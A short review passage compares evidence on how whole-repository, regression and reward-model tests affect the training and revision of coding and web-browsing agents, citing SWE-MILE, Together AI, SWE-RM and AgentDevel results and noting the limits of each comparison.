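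In SWE-MILE's experiments on writing whole repositories, the tests check the assembled program, so they are closer to integration tests. Its method scored 33.1% on NL2Repo, compared with 28.0% for a standard training method. Both methods learned from tests of the whole repository, so the comparison doesn't show what such tests add to separate checks on each part.

Together AI reports that its trained agent seemed to look for existing regression tests every time, to make sure its changes didn't break anything. The reward may well have encouraged this, but the report gives no count and no comparison with an agent trained without regression tests. *SWE-RM* (2025) trained a model to score patches without running them, and using its scores in the reward raised the result on SWE-bench Verified by 3 points over training with tests alone. That gain is in solved tasks and doesn't directly measure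 regressions.

The closest to a controlled comparison is *AgentDevel* (2026), which tests agents on web-browsing tasks. It repeatedly revises an agent, and a gate rejects revisions that fail too many tasks the agent could already do. Removing the gate produced the highest final scores, but the share of previously solved tasks that later failed rose from 3.1% to 14.8%. The gate chooses between finished versions and isn't part of a training reward, so the effect on a coding model could be quite different.
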